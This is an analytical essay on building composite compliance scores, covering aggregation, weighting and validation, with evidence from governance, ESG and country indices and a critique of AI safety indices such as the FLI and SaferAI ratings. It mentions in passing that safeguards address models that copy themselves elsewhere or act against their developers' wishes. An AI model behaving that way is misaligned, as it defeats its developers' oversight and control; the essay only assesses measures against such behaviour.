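Suppose a framework has six equally weighted clauses. Five concern the risk that users misunderstand the system, covering instructions, warnings, logs, training and contact details. The sixth is Article 15(5), which covers four kinds of attack. Misunderstanding then accounts for five sixths of the total score. If the assessor scores Article 15(5) by the share of its four safeguards in place, each kind of attack accounts for one twenty-fourth, so misunderstanding counts 20 times as much as data poisoning. Nobody chose that ratio, which results from how the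 drafters divided up their text.

In NIST's framework, for example, MEASURE 2.7, on security and resilience, is one of 72 subcategories, so a firm that fails it completely loses only 1.4% of an equally weighted total.

Splitting a clause also changes the hidden weights. If the builder of the six-clause score replaces Article 15(5) with four clauses, one for each kind of attack, the score has nine clauses and the attacks' share rises from 17% to 44%. That may or may not be an improvement, but the builder should decide on the weight deliberately. The builder can prevent the change by first averaging the clauses that concern each risk, then combining those averages with chosen weights.

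Statistical correlation is only a rough guide to which clauses belong together. The OECD handbook describes two indicators of how ready firms are for online business, the share that use the internet and the share that have a website. They had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. Including both might count the same thing twice, or they might measure different aspects of how firms adopt technology. The builder has to decide from what the indicators mean. For a compliance score the decision should be easier, because the builder can ask whether two clauses reduce the same risk.

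### Testing how far the result depends on the builder's choices

Firms C and D tie under equal weights, but moving five percentage points of weight from data governance to cybersecurity would put D 4.5 points behind C. Uncertainty analysis measures how much a result changes when the score's builder makes different reasonable choices, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices change it most.

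The OECD handbook demonstrates both on the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations composite of eight indicators such as patents, internet use and schooling. It ran many simulations for 23 countries and recorded every country's rank in each. Every simulation used a random choice of normalisation method, indicator to leave out (or none), aggregation rule, weighting method and, where that method needed one, expert whose weights to use.

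Countries moved by almost three places on average from their original ranks. With equal weights, changing only the aggregation method moved South Korea from fifth under the arithmetic mean to ninth under a version of the pairwise vote and sixteenth under the geometric mean, because it had many patents but very little internet use or income from royalties. The handbook concludes that if the simulated choices reflect real disagreement among experts, the index is not a robust measure of technological achievement.

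Of the five choices, the aggregation rule had the largest effect on its own, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in how far countries moved in the ranking. The normalisation method hardly mattered. About half of the variation came from combinations of choices, so builders should vary all the choices together rather than one at a time. When the analysts assumed everyone agreed on the arithmetic mean, the ranks became much more stable.

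A current example is the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries. Its audit found that the weights, the structure of the index and the choice between arithmetic and geometric means all affected the rankings, but mainly for a few countries in the middle. The OECD's analysts also found the middle ranks least stable. Leaders tend to score well on nearly everything and stragglers badly, so their ranks change little under most formulas.

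The most useful output of a compliance score is a range of ranks for each firm. If a firm ranks seventh but could rank anywhere from fourth to twelfth under other reasonable ways of combining the clause scores, a buyer can see that its rank is not a good reason to reject it in favour of the firm in sixth place.

Sensitivity analysis cannot recover differences that a clause score has already hidden. The invented systems X and Y both scored 75% for their safeguards, although their expected losses were 164 and 29. If their other clause scores are also equal, any formula that uses only clause scores will give both systems the same total. Ten thousand simulations with different weights and rules would each find no difference between the systems, and a reader could easily mistake this for an unusually robust result.

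### A single figure or a dashboard

Publishing the clause scores on a dashboard without a total avoids the many mistakes that can be made in combining them. The main argument for a total is that it gets more attention. Few people will read 72 subcategory scores, but a newspaper can report that a company fell from third to ninth, as happens with report cards on AI developers, and the company's directors will probably want to know why. A single figure also makes it easy to compare firms and to hold them to a promise of improvement. Opponents reply that the weights are arbitrary, and that a respectable total can hide a serious failure and make it harder to see what to fix.

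The United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index since 1990 to show that a country's progress involves more than income. The index combines life expectancy, education and income into a single figure. Governments and journalists follow the yearly rankings closely, and they would hardly have given three separate tables the same attention.

Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of its three components. UNDP then switched to the geometric mean, which it still uses (*HDR25 Technical Notes*, 2025). Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, explained why in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. Under the old formula, an improvement in health counted the same however bad a country's health was, but a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than it did before.

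Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, agreed that full compensation had been dubious but objected to the new trade-offs between components. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra yearly income per person would make up for losing one year of life expectancy. The figure was about $9,000 in the richest countries. In Zimbabwe it was $0.51, so a policy that cut life expectancy there by a year and raised yearly income per person by 52 cents would have improved the country's score. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the highest average income was only 460 times the lowest.

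Under an equally weighted geometric mean, a point on one component is worth more the lower that component's score is, and the relative value of a point on each of two components is the inverse ratio of their scores. Zimbabwe's income was so low that a few cents made a noticeable proportional difference to its income score. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) compares the old and new formulas for the Human Development Index. Other things being equal, an extra year of life raised the old index by the same amount everywhere, but it raises the new one by more in a rich, well-educated country.

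Rodríguez thought it wrong to read these figures as the value of a longer life, arguing that the index measures people's capabilities, or real opportunities to lead a life they value, and that an extra dollar adds almost nothing to those in a rich country. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that anyone who cares how far one component can replace another already cares about trade-offs, and recommended a different formula that also limits such replacement. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that this alternative has more sensible trade-offs but the official index has more sensible rankings.

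A compliance score can have the same problem. If Firm D's scores change from 100, 70 and 10 to 91, 70 and 11, its geometric mean rises very slightly. If data governance, which fell nine points, protects against a much larger risk than cybersecurity, which rose one, the firm has become more dangerous while its score has improved. The geometric mean is still probably the better default when nobody has good loss estimates, because it exposes firms with very uneven scores. But the score's builder needs to check how many points on one clause offset a point on another at a few realistic scores, especially very low ones. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, expected that most users of that index would not notice how its implicit weights had changed, and users of a compliance dashboard are unlikely to be more attentive.

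Some indices use different averaging methods at different levels. According to *An Italian Gender Equality Index* (2025), the European Union's 2025 Gender Equality Index takes arithmetic means of its 27 indicators within 13 sub-domains, then uses geometric means to combine the sub-domains into six domains and the domains into a single score. Good results can therefore fully offset bad ones among the closely related indicators in a sub-domain, but only partly across different areas of life.

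A dashboard can also let its users choose. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), built for the code of practice on the most capable AI models under the EU AI Act, lets them switch between averaging all of a model's test results and averaging only its worst result on each item. They can also set a weight *w* that combines the model's safety score *s* with a measure of its capability *c*:

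score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 70 gets a combined score of 80 when *w* is 0, about 49 when it is 0.5, and 30 when it is 1. Users can change *w* to see how much the combined score depends on whether capability itself counts as a danger.

Publishing the total with its components keeps most of the advantages of both approaches. But the choice of components matters more than how they are displayed. A dashboard would still show 75% for both X and Y unless it showed a separate score for each kind of attack.

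## Do governance scores predict outcomes? Evidence from companies and countries

AI compliance scores are too new to have much of a track record, but investors and policymakers have used scores for the governance of companies and countries since the 1990s. Like AI compliance scores, these add up marks for a list of desirable or undesirable features. Researchers have since separated several of these scores into their components and compared them with later outcomes.

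### Six provisions out of twenty-four

In 1990 the Investor Responsibility Research Center began publishing surveys of 24 governance provisions at large US companies. Most of the provisions make it harder for shareholders to remove managers. In 2003 the economists Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick gave each company one point per provision and found that companies with more points had lower market values and share returns in the 1990s. Investors and academics soon adopted the total as a general measure of bad governance.

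Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, asked which of the 24 provisions accounted for this result. They chose their suspects by looking at how shareholders had voted, not at share prices. In 2003 and 2004, shareholders repeatedly proposed and passed non-binding resolutions against six of the provisions:

- Staggered boards: only some of the directors, usually a third, face election each year, so shareholders cannot replace a majority at once.
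- Poison pills: these make it impractical for a hostile bidder to buy a large block of shares while the current board is in office.
- Golden parachutes: executives who lose their jobs after a takeover receive large payments.
- Three kinds of voting hurdle: shareholders usually need more than a simple majority to change the bylaws, change the charter or approve a merger.

Thirteen of the other 18 provisions had not attracted a single resolution in those two years.

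Each survey covered 1,400 to 1,800 companies, which made up more than 90% of the US stock market by value. Bebchuk and colleagues measured each company's value by Tobin's Q, roughly the market value of its assets divided by their value in the accounts. After they adjusted for industry, size, age, profitability and other differences, each additional provision from the six was associated with a valuation about 4% lower, while each additional one from the other 18 was associated with a valuation about 1% higher.

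They also tested each of the 24 provisions separately, in four ways. All six had a significant negative link with company value in every test. Seventeen of the other 18 had no such link in any test. The evidence was mixed for the remaining one, pension parachutes, a rare provision that stops a buyer from using a company's surplus pension money to pay for the takeover.

The original total therefore hid large differences between companies. It correlated at 0.89 with the number of provisions a company had from the 18, but at only 0.74 with the number it had from the six. Of two companies with ten points each, one might have five of the six provisions and the other none. If we take the estimates at face value, the first company's valuation would be about a quarter lower than the second's.

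The six provisions were also only weakly correlated with one another. Nine of the 15 pairs correlated at less than 0.1, and the highest correlation was 0.31. Choosing provisions for internal consistency would probably have ruled out this list, although it predicted value better than the full list.

One of the discarded items was "blank check preferred stock", a class of shares whose terms the board can set later. The surveys counted it as a takeover defence because companies often use it to create poison pills. But in 2002 about 45% of the companies without it had a poison pill anyway. A compliance checklist has the same flaw if it records whether a firm owns a particular scanning tool instead of whether anyone screens the training data.

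Bebchuk and colleagues criticised commercial ratings for taking a "kitchen sink" approach, with one using 61 elements and another more than 600. Companies could raise these ratings with irrelevant changes, then use the better rating as an excuse to avoid the few changes that mattered. They could do the same with a long list of AI safeguards.

Their results are a weaker reason for deleting items. Companies that have one provision tend to have others, so the effect of each is hard to estimate. Bebchuk and colleagues did not rule out that some of the 18 were harmful. Similarly, a safeguard against a rare attack might show no association with losses for many years and still be worth having.

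Even the list of six may mix provisions with opposite effects. *What Matters in Governance?* (Martijn Cremers, Saura Masconale and Simone Sepe, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) covers a longer period, 1978 to 2008. Over those years, the three provisions that directors can adopt on their own (poison pills, golden parachutes and hurdles for changing the bylaws) were associated with lower company value, while the three that need shareholders' approval (staggered boards and hurdles for mergers and charter changes) were associated with higher value. Cremers, Masconale and Sepe suggest that shareholders who agree to protect a board give it time to finish projects whose value outsiders cannot yet see. If so, two companies could each score three out of six, one for three harmful provisions and the other for three useful ones.

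It is hard to say who is right, because a longer period provides more evidence but a provision's effect can also change over time. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that some state takeover laws mattered in the late 1980s but became largely irrelevant once boards could rely on poison pills. AI safeguards may well become outdated faster, so evidence that one reduced losses three years ago is only a modest reason to give it points today.

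### When the items themselves are wrong

These studies assumed that the surveys had recorded the provisions correctly. In *Cleaning Corporate Governance*, Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues (2021) compared the survey entries with the companies' charters and the relevant state laws. They could check 17 of the 24 provisions and corrected an entry only when it could not be right. Even so, the 24-point total was wrong for 83% of the company-years they could match. The error rate rose from 74% in 1990 to 89% in 2006.

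A total can be wrong this often even when each item is usually scored correctly. If a scorer gets each of 17 items right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all 17 will be right only 0.9¹⁷ = 17% of the time. Some errors cancel out in the total, but many did not here. The errors in the total had a standard deviation of 1.83 points, compared with 2.71 for the index.

The surveys were far less accurate on some items than on others. By 2006, about 85% of companies had charters that protected directors from paying damages for carelessness, but the surveys recorded this protection at only 27%. Frankenreiter and colleagues suspect that readers with little legal training missed provisions written in technical language. The surveys also seem to have left out state laws that protect directors automatically.

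The six provisions come from the same surveys. In a simple comparison, the entries disagreed with the charters 17% of the time for staggered boards and 31% for merger hurdles. Some of these disagreements may not be errors, since companies can put certain provisions in other documents. For limits on changing the charter, the entries disagreed 6% of the time if the item meant only limits on changing the whole charter, and 61% if it also included limits on changing parts of it.

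The errors affected the best-known finding about the index. Gompers and his co-authors had calculated that an investor who bought shares in roughly the best-governed tenth of companies and bet against the worst-governed tenth would have earned 8.9% a year more than standard risk factors explain. With corrected data, Frankenreiter and colleagues got between 6.2% and 7.3%. For most of these estimates they could check only about 42% of the company-years, so a full correction might change the figure further. They did not repeat the tests of the six provisions, so we don't know how the errors affected those results.

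Splitting a broad AI clause therefore gives scorers more items to get wrong. A scorer who replaces one vague question with ten precise ones also needs someone who understands both the engineering and the law to help check a sample of the answers against the original evidence.

### Commercial ratings, restatements and lawsuits

Commercial governance ratings use more data and more elaborate formulas than an index with one point per provision. The companies that sell them also made bolder claims, and one suggested that its ratings could have helped investors avoid the losses at Enron and WorldCom, which collapsed in accounting scandals. Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010) tested four commercial ratings in *Rating the ratings* and concluded that the ratings did not predict outcomes well enough to support most of the sellers' claims.

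In their 2008 working paper, Daines and colleagues compared four ratings from the end of 2005 with later restatements of accounts, class-action lawsuits, profitability, market value and share returns. Three of the ratings, from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) and The Corporate Library, covered governance in general. The fourth, from Audit Integrity, mainly covered the risk of misleading accounts. The sample had between 1,565 and 6,714 US companies, depending on the rating.

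The ISS and GMI ratings correlated at 0.48, but the other five pairs of ratings were nearly uncorrelated, with correlations between about −0.01 and 0.08. A company could therefore look well governed or badly governed depending on which rating its investors bought.

Daines and colleagues found that GMI's rating was the best predictor of restatements. They first predicted restatements from financial data alone and then added the rating. Of the 1,489 companies in this test, 108 had restated their accounts.

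| | Financial data alone | Financial data and GMI rating |
|---|---|---|
| Restating companies flagged | 11 | 28 |
| Other companies flagged by mistake | 87 | 212 |
| Share of flagged companies that restated | 11% | 12% |
| Share of all companies classified correctly | 88% | 80% |

The rating added some information, since with it the model flagged more than twice as many companies and was no less accurate about the ones it flagged. But nearly nine in ten of the flagged companies did not restate their accounts. Predicting that no company would restate would have been correct 93% of the time, but it would have found none of the companies that did.

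Adding GMI's rating caught 17 more restating companies and caused 125 more false alarms, so the rating is worth using if missing a restatement does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm. An AI regulator deciding which systems to inspect might accept those odds, since an unnecessary inspection usually does much less harm than a serious accident. But those odds are too poor for a customer to treat the rating as a verdict on one company.

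These figures probably overstate how well the rating predicts outcomes, because Daines and colleagues tested the model on the same companies they used to fit it. They note that it would do no better on new ones.

ISS's rating, perhaps the most prominent of the four, had almost no predictive power for any of the outcomes. It was also only weakly related to ISS's own recommendations on how shareholders should vote. Audit Integrity's narrower rating was the best predictor overall. Companies with better scores had fewer restatements and lawsuits, higher profits and better share returns, although much of the difference in returns came from the worst-scoring tenth of companies.

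The sub-scores show more directly what a broad score can hide. The Corporate Library's overall grade had no significant association with restatements, but its accounting sub-score did. Combining accounting with takeover defences, executive pay and the board apparently hid that association. However, ISS's auditing sub-score showed no such association in the main tests, so a narrow label does not guarantee that a score is predictive. Even if a score marks each kind of attack under Article 15(5) separately, someone still needs to check that each mark predicts the results of that kind of attack.

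### Why six raters disagree about the same companies

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings assess how responsibly a company behaves, from its water use to its treatment of workers. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six large providers for the same 924 companies in 2014. The providers' ratings correlated at 0.54 on average, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99.

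Berg and colleagues sorted the providers' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as energy, taxes and labour practices. They averaged each provider's indicators within a category and estimated how much weight the provider gave it. They then divided the disagreement between providers into three parts:

- Scope (38% of the disagreement): one provider scores a category that another leaves out.
- Measurement (56%): both score the category but give the company different marks. For labour practices, one might count how many workers leave and the other how many take the company to court.
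- Weight (6%): they value the same category differently.

To see how this works, let *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ be two providers' marks for a shared category *j*, and let *u*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ be the weights they use. With a common weight *w*ⱼ estimated from both ratings, the gap between their totals is the sum of

measurement = Σⱼ (*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)*w*ⱼ

weight = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ(*u*ⱼ − *w*ⱼ) − Σⱼ *b*ⱼ(*v*ⱼ − *w*ⱼ)

and scope, which is the difference in points from categories that only one of them scores.

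A 2020 draft of the study compares two providers' ratings of the mining company Barrick Gold. One rated it 0.52 standard deviations above average and the other 1.10 below. Of the estimated gap of 1.60, differences in measurement accounted for 0.77, weight for 0.42 and scope for 0.41. The providers' different views of executive pay made up about a third of the total gap.

The exact percentages depend on the method. A second method in the draft gave scope and measurement about equal importance, but weight mattered little under both. People who build compliance scores often argue at length about weights, and these results suggest they should spend more of that time on what counts as evidence for each mark.

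The ESG ratings show that finer categories are not enough to solve the problem seen in the earlier studies. In the draft, the providers' scores correlated at only 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, compared with 0.53 for the environment as a whole. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average, so a broad score can hide disagreement that appears in finer ones. The average correlation was only 0.59 even on whether the same person was chief executive and chair of the board, which is public record.

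Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, meaning that a company with a high mark in one category tended to get high marks from the same provider in the others. After they allowed for differences between companies, and for each company's strengths and weaknesses in particular categories, this effect explained about 15% of the variation in marks. One possible reason is that rating agencies usually assign analysts to companies rather than categories, so an analyst's general opinion of a company can affect all its marks.

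A compliance tool could replace its single mark for Article 15(5) with one for each of the four kinds of attack. But an assessor impressed by Firm A's careful vetting of training data might also give it a good mark for defences against manipulated inputs, even though it has none. The four marks would then reflect a single opinion. Assigning one specialist to each kind of attack across many firms would help, as would testing each attack separately. Without a change like this in how assessors gather evidence, splitting the clause could make a score look more informative than it is.

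Disagreement does not make the ratings worthless. Random errors in a score usually make its link with an outcome look weaker than it is:

estimated effect = true effect × share of the score's variation that is real

In *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (2022), Berg, Koelbel and colleagues used ratings from other agencies to correct for this noise, and the estimated effects of ESG ratings on share returns grew by a median factor of 2.1. If the formula's assumptions hold, this implies that only about half of the variation in a typical rating was real. Noise could therefore explain some of the weak results for commercial governance ratings. But correction does not always strengthen a result. The errors in the 24-provision index were not random, and correcting them weakened the link with returns.

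Requiring all raters to use one method would remove their disagreement but wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would entrench an imperfect measure and discourage people from improving it. Regulators could instead standardise the evidence that AI developers disclose and let several assessors score it, which would at least show where the assessors' judgements differ.

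### Six scores for countries, or one?

The Worldwide Governance Indicators score more than 200 countries on six aspects of government: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law and control of corruption. Each indicator combines data from many sources. In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, Langbein and Knack (2010) used several statistical methods to test whether the six indicators measure different things, and concluded that they appear to measure the same broad concept.

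Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, who created the indicators, replied in *Response to: "The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?"* (2010). Langbein and Knack had tested one model in which some aspects of governance cause others, and another in which a single underlying quality drives all six. Both models fitted the data well, but Kaufmann and colleagues pointed out that this was inevitable because both tests relied on the same high correlations. Education and earnings also correlate, perhaps because education raises earnings or because able people tend to have more of both, but they are still different things.

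Kaufmann and colleagues are right about that, and it is equally true of safeguards that tend to occur in the same firms. But someone who publishes six scores also needs evidence that the differences between them mean something. High correlations make this difficult, because most of what two scores share disappears when one is subtracted from the other, while their errors remain. If two scores have equal spread and independent errors, the share of variation in their difference that is real is

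(*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *r* is the average share of real variation in each score and *c* is the correlation between them. Suppose the scores for the rule of law and control of corruption are each 95% reliable and correlate at 0.90. Then only (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 50% of the variation in the gap between them is real. Both scores would be excellent for comparing countries, but a government could easily be wrong about which of its two problems was worse.

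Langbein and Knack's results give users good reason to be careful with small gaps between the six indicators, though they don't prove that the indicators measure one thing. The same caution applies to a firm with separate marks for four kinds of attack. Cases where two indicators diverge would provide more convincing evidence. For example, researchers could check whether contracts go unenforced without bribery becoming common in a country with honest officials but weak courts.

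*What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?* (Thomas, 2009) raised the more basic objection that nobody had established that the indicators measured what they were named for. Researchers might therefore be using "wrong data, rather than poor data", a problem that more precise estimates would not fix.

*Response to "What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?"* (Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, 2009) argues that construct validity is of little use for judging the indicators, because scholars disagree about how to define terms such as "governance". Kaufmann and his colleagues added that Thomas was free to build a better measure. They also objected to choosing measures by whether they correlate with what a theory predicts, because researchers could then no longer use those measures to test the theory.

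Their deliberately silly example is a theory that countries early in the alphabet are less corrupt. Their corruption indicator would fail the test because it has almost no correlation with alphabetical order (−0.06). The alphabetical order of countries' three-letter codes has a correlation of 0.85, so it would pass easily and, by this logic, be the better measure of corruption.

Circular reasoning is a real danger for AI scores too. If a company chooses its compliance questions because they match past incidents, it cannot cite those incidents as proof that the score works, and must test the score on incidents that played no part in choosing the questions. But the alphabet example shows only that a bad theory makes a bad test. A sensible validation uses several well-supported predictions, and when one fails, the theory may be wrong rather than the measure. Checking whether two indicators with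 different names behave differently also requires very little theory. In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project* (2007), Kaufmann and colleagues had defended their six categories as distinguishable in the data, which is a claim about discriminant validity, although they did not call it that.

Their better objection was that Thomas had not shown any practical consequence, though she could have used the published data to test the indicators against outcomes of her choice. Whether validity matters in practice depends largely on the decision. An investor who wants to avoid badly run countries may do well enough with a score that blends everything. A minister choosing between new courts and a new anti-corruption agency needs to know that the two scores measure different problems.

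### Share prices are not safety

Most of the company studies test whether governance is good for shareholders. Share prices reflect harm only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it. If a hiring system leaks applicants' medical details, the applicants may suffer badly while the share price barely moves. An analyst who kept only the safeguards associated with higher share prices might discard those that cost a company money and mainly protect other people. Researchers have also tested hospital scores against patient deaths and cybersecurity scores against security breaches, which are closer to the kind of harm that matters here.

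Restatements and lawsuits are also closer, but both depend on someone noticing a problem. Daines and colleagues observe that a company needs some ability to detect mistakes before it can restate its accounts. An AI developer that keeps good logs may report more incidents than a careless one that never learns about its own, so comparing scores with reported incidents could make the better developer look worse.

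An association also does not show what would happen if a company changed its safeguards. Managers of companies with low market values have more reason to fear a takeover, so low value may lead to takeover defences, and the defences may also lower value. Bebchuk and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They found that companies with more of the six provisions in 1990 had lower values in 1998 to 2002, after allowing for their values in 1990, and that a company's value tended to fall when it added provisions. Both results are consistent with the provisions lowering value, but Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge that neither proves it.

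This problem could hide a real benefit of AI safeguards. The firms attacked most often have the strongest reason to invest in defences, so the best-defended firms may also report the most attacks, even if their defences work. Researchers could learn more by comparing later losses at firms that added a safeguard for a reason unrelated to their risk of attack, such as a large customer's demand, with losses at similar firms that did not add one.

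## What current AI safety and compliance scores reveal and hide

Most public scores for AI developers date from 2023 or later, and they measure very different things. Some are based on experts' opinions of each company, while others rate the wording of company policies or a model's answers to test questions. Other scores cover whole countries. Most of these scores contain items at least as broad as Article 15(5).

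### Expert grades for whole domains

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, although not every expert graded every domain.

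Each expert gives a company one letter grade for each domain and decides how much each indicator counts toward it. The institute averages the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores. An A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Total |
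|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
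| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C for current harms. The domain's nine indicators include four sets of safety benchmarks, watermarks that identify AI-generated content, protection of users' data, past incidents and military work. OpenAI's benchmark results were among the strongest, while Google DeepMind earned praise for its watermarking. For both companies, the experts also considered lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to deaths. Someone who worries mainly about unmarked fake videos would learn little from the shared C.

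Several individual indicators are also broad. "Dangerous Capability Evaluations" covers tests for cyberattacks, self-replication and influence operations. "Risk Treatment" covers security against model theft, safeguards against misuse by users, and evidence that the model won't cause harm of its own accord. A company could do well on one part of an indicator and neglect the others.

The index also leaves out an important source of risk, weak protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies rarely disclose what they spend on this protection, so the Future of Life Institute can't assess it. The institute instead looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. In the information-sharing domain, companies earn credit for signing voluntary commitments and answering the institute's own survey, which are fair signs of openness but weak evidence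 that an attack would fail.

Letting experts set the weights allows them to react to a serious failing that a fixed formula would average out, but it also makes the grades hard to check. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the experts agreed. The experts clearly differed on how to treat missing evidence. When grading governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there.

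### What other formulas would do to the ranking

The published letters are enough to recalculate the totals under the averaging rules discussed earlier.

| Company | Arithmetic mean of letters | Geometric mean of letters | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.45 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.05 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.87 | D |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0 | F |
| The other five | 0.12 to 0.68 | 0 | F |

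The arithmetic mean separates all nine companies, which suits a report card meant to encourage improvement. But it also lets high grades in some areas fully offset low grades in others. For example, Anthropic could more than make up for a fall from D+ to F in existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI, by raising its governance grade from B to A and its information sharing grade from B+ to A-.

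The minimum rules that out and shows that even the leaders do badly in at least one domain. But it ranks Anthropic and OpenAI equally, although Anthropic has the better grade in four of the six domains. It also ranks Meta and Mistral equally. Existential safety is the lowest grade, or tied for the lowest, at all nine companies, so the minimum is each company's grade for existential safety. The 33 indicators in the other domains would have no effect on the ranking.

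The geometric mean gives the top three companies different scores, slightly lowered by their uneven grades. The other six companies score zero because each has an F in existential safety. Meta could therefore improve its whistleblower protection, testing and safety framework without changing its score.

These zeros are partly due to rounding. The institute rounds down to the nearest letter, so an F can stand for any score below 0.7. It lists OpenAI's total of 2.28 as a C in its tables but as a C+ in one passage. The C is correct because a C+ starts at 2.3. Mistral's published total of 0.33 implies that its six domain scores add up to about 2. Its D- for information sharing accounts for less than 1 of that, so its five Fs must add up to about 1. If Meta's F stood for 0.3 and its other scores equalled their letter values, its geometric mean would be 0.96 instead of zero.

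Rounding can even change the companies' order. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.88 to 0.87 in the published totals, but Alibaba Cloud leads by 0.68 to 0.57 when the totals are calculated from the letter grades alone. Their ranks are therefore a poor basis for choosing between them. For most decisions, the six domain grades are more useful than any of the totals.

### Scoring what companies promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), writing for the research nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies on their safety frameworks alone. A safety framework here is a company's published policy for preventing catastrophes from its most advanced models.

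Each of the 12 companies' policies received a score on 65 criteria, using a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They have fixed weights and belong to four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Total scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would total 54%.

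Readers can check this assessment much more easily than the institute's index, because Stelling and colleagues give their reasoning and the relevant quotations for the 780 individual scores. One researcher first scored three dimensions and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed everything until few disagreements remained. This review made the scores consistent, but because the researchers did not score independently, readers can't tell how often separate teams would have agreed. The assessment discloses that SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%.

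Five companies appear in both this ranking and the institute's. Both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five, but SaferAI places Meta (21%) above Google DeepMind (20%), while the institute places Google DeepMind (2.01) above Meta (1.32).

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of what to score. The institute also considers research, test results and other conduct, while SaferAI looks only at explicit commitments. Meta's policy describes in more detail how its models could lead to catastrophe, so it scores 41% for risk modelling, against 13% for Google DeepMind's. For looking out for new risks after release, Meta's policy scores 63% and Google DeepMind's 10%. Google DeepMind's policy relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which earn fewer points than a firm promise.

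Yet Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta on all three main kinds of protective measure in SaferAI's assessment. Meta's one-point lead comes from the rest of the policy. The institute's experts gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- even on safety frameworks alone, where the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence. Differences this small could easily come from judgement or timing.

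A company's policy may also differ from its practice. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing the model and its tests. A company with strong internal practices but a brief policy could score too low. The criteria also don't test whether a commitment is any good. A company can earn points for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high.

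On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider leaders in AI capability. The leaders could learn from these policies. But a company with less powerful models may find ambitious promises easier to make because it faces less pressure to act on them, so its policy could look better than its practice.

### Similar marks for different protections

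SaferAI publishes its scores in enough detail to show what "risk treatment" hides. Half of that score comes from three kinds of measure:

- Containment: security that stops people from stealing the model, or the model from copying itself elsewhere.
- Deployment: safeguards against misuse, such as filters on what users ask and what the model answers.
- Assurance: evidence that a model with dangerous abilities won't cause harm of its own accord.

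The other half comes from monitoring, which includes repeated tests of the model and of the measures themselves. The formula is

risk treatment = 0.5 × (0.35 × containment + 0.35 × deployment + 0.3 × assurance) + 0.5 × monitoring

Four companies have totals within five points of one another.

| Company | Containment | Deployment | Assurance | Monitoring | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
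| Microsoft | 49% | 25% | 5% | 29% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 40% | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| G42 | 34% | 30% | 2% | 25% | 24% |
| Amazon | 74% | 25% | 10% | 8% | 23% |

Microsoft and Google DeepMind have almost the same score in the last column, but Microsoft's policy is much stronger on theft, while Google DeepMind's is stronger on misuse and on models that act against their developers' wishes. Amazon scores three times as high as Google DeepMind for containment but has the lowest total of the four.

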